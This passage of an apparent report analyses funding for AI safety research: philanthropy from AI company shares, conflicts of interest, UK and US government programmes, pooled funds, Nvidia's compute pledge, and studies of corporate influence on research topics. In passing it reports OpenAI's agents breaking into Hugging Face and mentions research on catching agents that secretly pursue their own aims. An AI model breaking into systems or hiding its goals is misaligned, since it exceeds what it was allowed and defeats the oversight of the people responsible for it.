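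Reich objected that even in earlier periods of great new wealth, rich people gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year. Advisers encourage the newly rich to put shares in a donor-advised fund, take the tax deduction and decide later which charities get the money. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that many of the very rich give little at first because they are busy.

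The table applies different rates to Berger's $400 billion. The last column uses an invented figure of 5% for the share of giving that goes to AI safety.

| Share given each year | Total | AI safety at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1.5% (Reich's historical rate) | $4–6 billion | $200–300 million |
| 5% (the usual minimum for private foundations) | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% (Berger's assumption) | $40 billion | $2 billion |

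At 10%, the new money would roughly double the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for the field in 2026, but at Reich's rate it would add less than a fifth.

Reich's objection is strong, but his rate mainly measures how much of their wealth rich people give away, while Ransohoff's measures how quickly donors spend money they have already set aside for charity. If a founder worth $20 billion put $16 billion into a foundation that spent 10% a year, charities would receive $1.6 billion in the first year, or 8% of the original fortune. If the founder instead gave away 1.25% of the $20 billion, charities would receive $250 million. Past giving is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that founders will fulfil their pledges than to doubt that foundations will spend the money they already hold.

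Donor-advised funds fall in between. Berger thought they paid out around 20% of their assets a year on average, far more than most foundations. Reich accepted that industry reports give averages of 15% to 20%, but said the reports do not show each account separately. A few donors who empty their accounts quickly can raise the average even if many others leave their money untouched.

Reich also gave a reason why Ransohoff's estimate could be too low. Many of these donors expect AI to transform the world within 10 or 20 years, so they have little reason to save money for later charity, and they may want to reduce the dangers along the way. These beliefs should make them spend faster than earlier generations did, though it is too soon to know whether they will.

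The forecast is already affecting what other donors do. In November 2026 Coefficient and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, committed another $3.5 billion to global health programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that they are spending sooner partly because they expect other donors to arrive and want larger projects ready for them. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new diseases, had made a similar argument about his own donations a year earlier. A dollar may do more good before a large amount of new money arrives than after. If that money is late, though, charities that expanded early could run short.

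### What happens when a fortune fails

The main warning is Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. That November his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt after he had misused customers' deposits. The fund's staff resigned, and many grants they had promised never arrived.

Some charities also lost money they had already received. US bankruptcy law can allow the people winding up a failed company to reclaim payments it made earlier to repay its creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to return about $26.8 million.

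Anthropic's donors are unlikely to cause that second kind of loss. The company sells a real product, and Kaufman told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations of shares that employees had legitimately earned. A charity that had already sold its shares could keep the money.

A charity still waiting for promised shares would be nearly as exposed as FTX's grantees were. Suppose an employee promises an institute enough Anthropic shares to provide $3 million a year for three years at today's price, and the price halves after the first payment. The institute would get $6 million instead of $9 million. If the company collapsed as FTX did, the institute would lose the second and third payments and might have to return the first.

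Vitalik Buterin's 2021 donation to the Future of Life Institute may be a better guide than FTX because it involved no fraud. When it sold assets, the institute still lost almost a third of the value it had recorded. A loss of a third would cut the $144 billion from Anthropic's fund, employees and match to $96 billion. The lock-up adds to this risk because employees cannot sell early even if they expect the price to fall.

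Having several donors would give less protection than usual, because a general fall in the value of AI companies would shrink the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's fund and the employees' accounts at the same time. It would probably also hurt Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic. By contrast, when FTX failed, Moskovitz's money came from a different industry. A fall is a practical concern, since EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections.

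If AI companies become more valuable because their models are more capable, charitable money for safety research will grow as the work becomes more urgent. But share prices can also fall because rivals' cheap models drive down profits. The dangerous capabilities would then still exist, and might even spread faster, while the money to study them disappeared.

### Outside scrutiny and the share price

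In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, published by the news site The Next Web in September 2026, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative" of their valuations. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Stan notes that Redwood relies on Coefficient, whose chief executive expects AI wealth to bring much more money into philanthropy.

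This overstates the current situation, because Coefficient's money still comes mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, and a fall in OpenAI's value would not by itself have ended Redwood's grant. The warning would be fair if AI shares replaced that fortune as the main source.

The possible conflict of interest is unusually large. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price reduces the value of the Public Benefit Fund by about $740 million, which is more than Manifund's total for all AI safety philanthropy in 2025. An evaluator who found a serious fault in an Anthropic model could easily cause a fall of that size. If the evaluator's next grant was to come from the fund, publishing the finding would reduce the money available for the evaluator's own work.

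A charity can avoid much of this direct exposure by selling donated shares at once, but the fear of offending a donor who may give again is harder to remove. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. He thought competition would make it hard for companies to resist pressure unless the whole industry faced some form of accountability.

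Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem. Its safety policy of February 2026 recommends that outside bodies review companies' safety claims, and requires them to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's development and co-founded the grantmaker that became Coefficient, wrote that Anthropic's employees could become "a major source of donations" for possible reviewers. A nonprofit that held shares donated by employees would clearly have a financial interest. It is much less clear whether a nonprofit would still have one if it had sold the shares and hoped to receive more.

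Critics fear that donors will favour work that makes AI companies look responsible over campaigns to stop them. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her accusation alone is weak evidence, since funders reject most groups and may think a campaign is ineffective. But donors may also prefer charities whose views they share. Many staff at safety nonprofits and at Anthropic know each other and think alike, so even a donor with no wish to protect the company might fund few of its harshest critics.

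Large donors may also let existing grantmakers decide where their money goes. Reich thinks many rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two. Giving through an organisation such as Coefficient would let them do all three. Berger expected such donors to follow existing grantmakers' advice well under half the time, partly because about half of the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation.

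### Rules for taking the money

Safety organisations have very different rules on taking money from AI companies and their employees. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The Tarbell Center, which funds journalism, also refuses gifts from companies that develop the most advanced AI and from their current employees. Epoch AI, which tracks the technology's progress, accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policies on gifts from those companies' employees.

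The stricter rules still leave gaps. METR's stated rule would let it accept a donation from an engineer who owned $50 million of Anthropic shares but did not work with METR, although METR says it is stricter in practice and has turned gifts down. Tarbell's rule covers current employees but not former employees who still own shares. A donor-advised fund can also make a grant without naming the donor, in which case the charity cannot check whether its rule applies.

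A group that refuses donations from AI company employees may become even more dependent on Coefficient, and will have less to spend on salaries than groups that accept them. The best protection is probably a large, unconditional cash gift, paid years in advance by someone whose future support the recipient doesn't need, but few donors want to give that way.

Pooling companies' money through an intermediary is another possible safeguard. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with philanthropic partners including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The fund had more than $10 million, and a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first. This put some distance between the companies and the researchers they funded, whose work might criticise them.

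That distance has since shrunk. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, took over. The fund still chose its latest 11 projects from more than 100 proposals, and some bear directly on the companies' products, including Apollo Research's work on ways to catch AI agents that secretly pursue aims of their own. Pooling the money makes it harder for one company to punish a critic, but it gives little protection to researchers whose findings would embarrass all the companies. The fund is also tiny compared with the companies that back it. Its original $10 million is about one seven-thousandth of the value of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund.

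Coefficient has promised to give its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity to remove its own financial interest. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), it will donate the shares as soon as it receives them, so neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will normally keep a stake.

The choice of charity weakens this remedy slightly. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August that it was giving the Against Malaria Foundation $212 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the charity later received $50 million from Coefficient's AI shares, Coefficient could cut its next grant by the same amount and spend the savings elsewhere, so it would still benefit from the shares. This is less likely while the charity has room for far more money. The charity says it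 could use $4 billion to $5 billion over six years.

The rule covers Coefficient's own investments, but not shares its donors hold or gifts they make after selling those shares. Coefficient invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and thousands of Anthropic employees may soon be able to give that much.

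## What governments fund now

Public money for AI research depends on yearly budgets and on who holds office, though it does not rise and fall with the share prices of AI companies. Most of it pays for general research, including work on better machine learning methods and on using AI in other sciences. Much less goes to research on preventing serious harm from AI.

### General AI research

The US National Science Foundation spends about $700 million a year on AI, according to *NSF Brief February 2026* by the Association of American Universities, whose members receive much of the money. The government's own estimate for 2025 is higher, at about $890 million, probably because it counts more of the AI work inside other computing programmes.

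NSF's best-known AI programme is a network of 29 research institutes at universities, which work with local businesses and civil society groups. Research teams compete for the awards through peer review. In 2023 NSF announced $140 million for seven institutes, averaging $20 million each, usually spread over four or five years. In July 2025 NSF joined the bank Capital One and the chipmaker Intel in a $100 million round for five institutes and a central hub. Their subjects include mental health, new materials, drug development and how people work with AI.

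In 2023 NSF said the institutes would promote "ethical and trustworthy" AI, and in 2025 that they would secure American leadership. A new justification doesn't always change the research, as some DARPA managers expected when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, but it may affect which proposals researchers think are worth writing.

NSF also tries to reduce the universities' shortage of compute. Its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computers, cloud services and data instead of cash. NSF calls the current pilot a "proof of concept" for a permanent national service. In 2026 NSF announced another $100 million for state and regional computing hubs. CHTC (2026), a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin, reports that an $83 million round for data systems that July included a project to connect large scientific data sets with computers, including NAIRR's.

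Companies share some of these costs. The Allen Institute for AI is building a set of open AI models for scientists with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia.

Some of the newer money pays for science done with AI rather than for research on AI itself. President Trump launched the Energy Department's Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect AI models with the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. NSF plans to contribute by funding automated laboratories and very large data sets for training AI, according to its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). A grant for a robot that runs chemistry experiments can count as AI spending even if researchers learn little from it about why AI models fail.

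NSF's whole budget is in dispute. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the White House asked for $3.96 billion for the agency, excluding an Antarctic icebreaker, which is less than half the $8.75 billion Congress provided for 2026. The request still included $655 million for AI, only 6% less than the universities' figure of $700 million. If the two figures cover the same work, AI's share of NSF's budget would rise from 8% to nearly 17%. The deepest cuts would fall on other subjects, but AI researchers would still lose something because AI draws on some of those subjects.

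Congress largely rejected the White House's proposed research cuts for 2026, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. For 2027, a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion for NSF, a fifth less than the year before, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) from FABBS, a federation of psychology and brain science societies.

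Money that Congress approves helps researchers only when an agency awards it. APS News (2026) reported that by April 2026 NSF had made far fewer awards than usual for that point in the year. The shortfall was particularly large in new grants and competitive renewals, which go through full peer review. The National Institutes of Health had made about 10,000 awards, compared with around 18,000 in earlier years.

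Canada has spent its AI funding on keeping researchers in the country. In 2017 its government gave the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) C$125 million for a national strategy built around three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Part of the money pays for research chairs, which help universities compete with companies for professors. In 2021 the government promised up to C$443.8 million more over ten years.

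The European Union is concentrating on compute. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and it has since enlarged the plan. Private investors would pay part of the cost and presumably want paying customers, so academics may get only a share of the capacity.

### The government safety institutes

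Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It tests leading AI models, does its own research and makes grants to outsiders. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

AISI is not a regulator and can't fine a company or stop it from releasing a model. It needs developers' cooperation to test their models before release. Carrillo (2026) reports in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* that AISI recently confirmed it will do such testing with OpenAI and others.

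The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its first grants to 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and services, such as hospitals and financial markets, from AI failures. Each project could receive up to £200,000, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, so the total was at most £4 million. In March 2025 AISI opened a Challenge Fund that offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad.

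The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how to apply to its Challenge Fund on its *Grants* page. Applicants send a short expression of interest, and AISI draws up a shortlist within two to four weeks. Each shortlisted team spends about two weeks improving its full application with a research sponsor, who is a member of AISI's staff. AISI decides within another four weeks. Applicants should propose work that would not happen without the grant, a condition meant to keep public money from replacing other funding.

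This is quick for a government, and the applicants get expert help. It also lets AISI influence the research question before it has agreed to pay for anything. The payment terms favour established universities, because AISI pays monthly in arrears and only if the team reports on its milestones. A hypothetical new nonprofit that spends £15,000 a month might need £30,000 of its own to cover salaries while it waits. AISI will consider one advance payment, but only in exceptional cases.

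Britain's other public funder of safety research is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government modelled on DARPA. Its programme directors choose a goal and look for teams to pursue it. One director received £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. ARIA also joined Google DeepMind and Schmidt Sciences in their 2026 call for research on the safety of interacting AI agents, according to Manifund.

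The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers and works on ways to measure their abilities and weaknesses. It also advises on a new programme for university researchers. The White House's 2027 request would cut NIST's budget, according to ASME.

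### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF announced that programme, AI Forge, in June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) says companies neglect many of the AI problems that matter most for national security because the solutions have no immediate commercial use. This resembles Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument, applied to a customer with unusual needs. DARPA (2026) says an AI system in a weapon or command centre may have to work with old equipment, pass strict certification and act too fast for a person to check each step.

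DARPA's *AI Forge* lists the programme's three subjects. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. AI control means keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to resist people who try to make it fail. Safety researchers with no interest in defence also study all three, so some of the results should be useful beyond the military.

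Only American universities, including military academies, can lead AI Forge projects. DARPA and NSF expected to pay from $750,000 to $3 million or more for work lasting up to a year, according to *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* by EverGlade, a consultancy that follows government grants. Manifund reports that awards were about $1.5 million for one year in the second round, which asked for short proposals by 6 November 2026. In a hypothetical budget, that could pay for six researchers at $150,000 each and leave $600,000 for compute and other costs.

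A one-year grant is short for a university, because a doctoral student usually needs four years or more and a professor can't safely hire one with funding that ends after the first. In the 1960s, DARPA's computing office paid students until they finished. But short awards let the agencies change direction as AI changes, and they suit groups that already have staff and computers.

AI Forge also brings the universities together with frontier laboratories and security officials in a forum whose members will share the results, preferably as open-source software. DARPA calls the research "pre-competitive", meaning that all the companies can use it before they compete on products. The arrangement may work less well on problems where a company thinks it is ahead, since it would have little reason to help its rivals catch up. The programme has published a report on the problems it wants to solve,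 but by December 2026 no project could have run for a full year.

### A pool with sixteen backers

Governments have also pooled money for AI safety with companies and charities. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million), according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the fund had 16 backers and more than £27 million. The backers include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia; four companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services); and foundations, donor funds and venture investors.

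Researchers can receive between £50,000 and £1 million. DIGIT reported at the launch that the project also offers cloud computing worth up to £5 million in total. Private investors can back projects that might become businesses.

More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied to the first round. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff chose 101 and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals and chose 60 to fund, or at most 7.5% of applicants. If the whole funding pool went to these projects, each received £450,000 on average.

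The winners work in a wide range of fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could control how AI systems behave, including what a system should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language that people can follow. The teams have been working for less than a year, so there is little basis yet for judging what the money has achieved.

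The project's main weakness so far is that researchers can't plan around it. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist who spoke for the project at its launch, left that year to run Resolution.

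NSF had tried a simpler partnership in 2023, when its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme awarded $10.9 million, less than a third of the Alignment Project's pool, with support from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Both partners gave mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's money, so the programme had essentially one private source. NSF wanted basic research that would lead to safe machine-learning systems, including everyday products as well as the most capable models.

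No AI company was among NSF's partners. The donors also benefited, because university departments respect NSF grants but might distrust a gift from a movement they had barely heard of. NSF gained extra money for a subject it already wanted to support. The Alignment Project gives its backers similar advantages, but some of those backers sell the systems the research is about.

### Who sets the questions?

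The Alignment Project's call gave priority to two questions. According to the AI Security Institute, these were how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try, and how to build systems that don't try to do them. Almost any technical approach could fit these questions, but they leave out much that critics of AI companies might want to study, such as whether a company follows its own safety policy.

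The timing is the best evidence that OpenAI did not choose the questions. Its £5.6 million contribution became public in February 2026, when AISI announced the winners, about seven months after the launch. The money made up a fifth of the pool, enough for about a dozen average projects, and probably allowed AISI to fund more of its shortlist. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, however, backed the project from the beginning. The amounts the other backers gave are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the pool came from companies.

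Companies also have links to the project through its seven advisers, who guide its "direction and research focus", according to the AI Security Institute. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The other five include Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

Bengio's position shows that conflicts of interest can also arise outside companies. He advised the programme and founded LawZero, which won one of its grants. The reviewers and the moderation board assessed the proposals, so his advisory role does not mean he helped choose his own organisation, and LawZero is an obvious candidate for this kind of funding. But AISI's announcement described LawZero's project at length without mentioning his advisory role. It should have briefly explained how AISI handled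 the overlap.

If AISI depends on companies, access to their models is probably a bigger reason than money. OpenAI's £5.6 million went into grants for outside researchers, and AISI could run its own laboratory without it. But AISI could not easily test an unreleased model if the developer refused to share it. A law requiring access would address that problem directly, while a ban on company donations would not.

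### One large pool or several small ones?

With pooled funding, a mathematician in one of the 42 countries could fill in one form instead of approaching 16 organisations. Companies can supply computing and models that a government would struggle to buy. Public officials run the competition, so a company that contributes cannot decide on its own which laboratory gets the money. OpenAI's Mia Glaese said the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Researchers who would refuse money from OpenAI may accept a grant from the British government.

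The main drawback is that 16 funders make only one decision. If DARPA and NSF had pooled their money, Michael Stonebraker could not have taken his database from one to the other. A team that wins a grant but later loses the funders' support faces the same problem.

This objection is less serious because the pool mostly doesn't replace its members' other grants. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA still run or join other competitions, and the pool's £27 million is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. A greater danger is that ministers will treat gifts from companies as a reason to spend less public money. The pool would then look just as large while its public share shrank, and the published figures would not show the change.

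### Nvidia's $250 million

In October 2026 Nvidia promised compute worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. That averages $50 million a year, so one year's compute would be worth more than the whole Alignment Project. Ministers had good reason to welcome the offer. According to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026), Britain has no leading AI developer of its own and wants to lead in managing the technology's risks instead.

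Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, found that Nvidia had not yet contracted any of the compute or agreed which firms would supply it, or on what commercial terms. Nvidia will provide it through British cloud companies that belong to its partner programme and use its chips.

The $250 million therefore measures what the gift is worth, and Nvidia's real cost could be much lower. To use invented prices, suppose the partners normally charge $2.50 to use one chip for an hour. At that price, $50 million buys 20 million hours, or about 2,300 chips running all year. If an hour costs only $1.50 to supply, the same gift costs $30 million, and researchers still get the same amount of computing.

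Reports differ on who will benefit from Nvidia's pledge. According to the summary of *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026), an agency report in trend.at, the pledge supports AISI. Dina lists the recipients as Imperial College London, a laboratory led by Oxford and another led by University College London, with most of the compute going to other British safety researchers. If Dina's list is complete, AISI gets nothing directly, and the worry about a government tester taking a company's money applies less to Nvidia's pledge than to the Alignment Project.

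Nvidia can still influence the research because a gift of chips helps some projects more than others. A team that wants to watch thousands of AI agents attack a computer network can use as many chips as it can get, while Bergemann and Morris, the economists in the Alignment Project, would probably have more use for another researcher. The work will also use Nvidia's software for running and securing agents, according to Dina. Teaching students to make agents safe with these tools may bring Nvidia future customers, even if the company never suggests a research question.

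British researchers already depend on Nvidia to some extent, because the public supercomputer in Bristol, Isambard-AI, runs on its chips. Refusing the gift would leave them with the same supplier and less computing power. The government could reduce Nvidia's influence by having an independent panel allocate the computing hours, letting researchers choose their own software, and adding public money for salaries. Carrillo reported that more than a week after the announcement, Imperial had not said which projects or departments would get the computing power.

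## What company money does to the choice of research topics

Nvidia's gift of chips will be more useful to some British safety projects than to others, whatever the company intends. Critics of company funding make the much broader claim that it has changed which questions AI researchers ask. It could do so in at least five ways, and each should show up differently in published papers.

| Channel | How it could change topics | What the papers should then show |
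|---|---|---|
| Direct grants | Academics propose what a company is likely to fund | Winners move towards the company's topics, while similar applicants who lost do not |
| Employment | Managers choose the projects | People's topics change after they join a company |
| Access to models and compute | Researchers pick questions that need what the company lends | Groups with access take up large experiments sooner than similar groups without it |
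| Conference sponsorship | Sponsors' staff help to plan the programme | Sponsored conferences drift towards the sponsors' topics faster than unsponsored ones |
| Widely cited work | Other researchers build on company papers and tools | People with no company money also change topics, after the company papers appear |

When companies influence research through widely cited papers, their other kinds of influence become harder to measure. If academics everywhere copy what Google publishes, papers with and without company money will look alike, even though Google has changed the whole field. A small difference between the two groups of papers could mean that company money has little effect, or that its influence has reached everyone.

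### The tobacco comparison

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) makes the harshest version of the charge, comparing technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, after reports linking smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette makers took out full-page newspaper advertisements promising to cooperate with people who protected public health. They also set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council could cite more than $130 million in support for independent research and nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

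Most of that money went to research unrelated to the effects of smoking on health. Lawyers usually decided which projects to fund, and they refused proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. They paid instead for basic research on cancer and for studies of other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. Much of this research was good, but the industry could bias the field without anyone faking a result by paying for work on other subjects.

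Abdalla and Abdalla did not accuse technology companies of planning the same thing as the tobacco companies. Lawsuits had exposed the tobacco companies' motives, but there had been no such litigation over technology companies' grants. They cited leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". They also noted that Google had questioned a watchdog's criticism because Oracle, a rival, had funded the watchdog.

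Their main evidence came from the CVs and web pages of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could trace the funding of 33 professors who had published on the ethics of AI. Of these, 19 (58%) had at some time received a grant or award from a large technology company. If past jobs, internships and student funding also count, 32 of the 33 had a financial tie to such a company.

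This shows that the ties were common, but not that they changed anyone's research. Among AI professors in general, 48 of 83 (also 58%) had received company grants or awards, so companies do not seem to have singled out the people who studied AI's harms. Supporting the tobacco comparison would also require evidence that companies rejected threatening proposals, and CVs do not list rejections.

Abdalla and Abdalla looked at workshops on ethics and fairness held from 2015 to 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Every workshop but one had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. The exception was about AI in finance, and its organisers included four heads of AI at big banks. Nobody has compared the programmes of sponsored and unsponsored AI conferences, but researchers who made that comparison for tobacco found that symposia with industry sponsors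 were more slanted and of poorer quality.

### Who cites whom

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied grants on a much larger scale, covering 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. They used a database of the funders acknowledged in each paper. About 10% of the papers listed company funding, 51% listed only other funders, and the rest listed none. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only other funders and 10 for papers with no listed funder.

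They also devised a measure called the Citation Preference Ratio, which divides the citations a group of papers receives by the number it would receive if every paper were equally popular. For example, if 1,000 papers received 20,000 citations in total and companies funded 100 of those papers, equal popularity would give the company-funded papers 2,000 citations. If they received 2,600, the ratio would be 1.3. A ratio above 1 means that researchers cite the group more than its size would predict. The actual ratio for company-funded papers had passed 1 by 2021.

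The ratio adjusts only for the number of papers. If 600 of the 2,600 citations went to one paper about a popular software tool, the other 99 papers would have received about as many citations as expected for 99 papers. This can easily happen, because researchers routinely cite the tools they use. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, a free program from Meta for building neural networks. Someone who cites PyTorch may have used it to study something Meta has no interest in.

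The full title of their paper also attributes "greater insularity" to company-funded research. Company-funded papers cite one another more than average, by about two percentage points, but papers with public or charitable funding favour their own group even more strongly, as do unfunded papers. Other differences are slight. Company-funded papers cite work that is about three months newer on average, and 77% of their citations go to the ten fields they cite most, compared with 72% for unfunded papers.

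Funding type also explains less of the variation in citations than Gnewuch and Ruas state. They give 13.3%, but 0.133 is the correlation between funding type and citations. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

### A narrower range of methods

Citations show which papers people use, but not which topics they have given up. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (*A narrowing of AI research?*, 2020) measured topics directly, using a program to sort the abstracts of AI papers posted online up to August 2020 into more than 550 topics. They counted the field as more diverse if its papers covered more topics, spread more evenly across them, and dealt with topics that seldom appear together.

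The diversity of AI research topics rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning took off, and levelled off from about 2017. The evidence that topics then narrowed is weaker, because only some measures of diversity fell.

Papers with a company author covered a smaller range of topics than other papers, even in samples of equal size. They dealt more with language, images, online recommendations, advertising and computer hardware, and less with health, law and ethics. The difference in range was less certain when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations and adjusted for how much each published. Only five of their 18 estimates clearly differed from zero, though in all five, companies covered a smaller range.

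Some of the organisations with the narrowest range of research topics were universities. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were in the same group as Google and Microsoft. These universities work with companies more than others do, so they may have picked up the companies' interests. But they also had unusually good access to computers and to students who wanted to learn deep learning, which could also explain their narrow focus.

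Companies' share of AI papers grew little in the years when the diversity of research topics levelled off, so companies could not have caused the change just by writing more papers. They would have had to influence what other people wrote. Klinger and colleagues say their analysis does not test whether this happened.

Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, studied the novelty rather than the topics of hundreds of thousands of conference papers published between 1995 and 2020. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined sources that other papers seldom cite together. In 2020 the median novelty score of academic teams was 2.8 times that of company teams. Academic teams still scored higher after adjustments for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige, so companies' choice of subfield cannot fully explain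 the difference. People who like conventional problems may also be more willing to work for companies, which could explain some of it.

Papers by mixed teams of academics and company employees were no more novel than those by company teams. Houssard also found that, in papers with published code, mixed teams combined topics in the conventional ways typical of company teams. Mixed teams were less likely than academic teams to formally publish their online drafts. About 23% of purely academic papers moved from draft to formal publication, compared with 14% of mixed papers and under 5% of company papers.

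Purely academic teams kept their own topics and habits. This is some evidence against the idea that companies have changed the whole field by example. It fits better with the idea that companies influence the people who work with them, through employment or access. But the companies may have picked academics who already shared their interests.

### What the laboratories publish on safety

The best-known frontier laboratories publish fairly little safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney et al., 2024) found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, an average of less than one per company per month.

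*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition of safety research, which included work on making models reliable, and added Meta and Microsoft. It compared papers published by the five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. About 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, and left most research on ethics and bias to universities.

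Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words about the risks of AI in everyday use. They found these words in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, and concluded that companies "severely neglect" such risks. The table shows six of their eight subjects. Each institution receives credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, and the percentages are shares of each group's papers on generative AI.

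| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| False statements and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about persuasion as often as universities did, and about false statements twice as often. If companies were avoiding subjects that might embarrass them, the largest gaps should be in subjects like these. The gaps in medicine and finance may exist because universities have medical and business schools, but the gap in misinformation is harder to explain this way. Some of the counts are so small that a few papers could change the comparison.

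The figures support a different complaint, that hardly anyone studies these risks. Neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them, although families had already sued Character.ai over harm to teenagers. Universities cannot easily study these risks themselves because the companies hold the records of users' conversations with chatbots. A company can therefore influence research by refusing access to those records as well as by granting it.

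Chesterman and Loy also argue that company research has shifted safety work towards testing before release and away from problems such as bias in systems already in use. They rely on Strauss and colleagues for this claim and add no new counts, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

Outsiders can't count the safety research that companies don't publish. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public research on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons. If one company studied how its chatbot affects lonely users but didn't publish the results, and another never studied the question, both would score zero in counts of published research.

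### Could something else explain the pattern?

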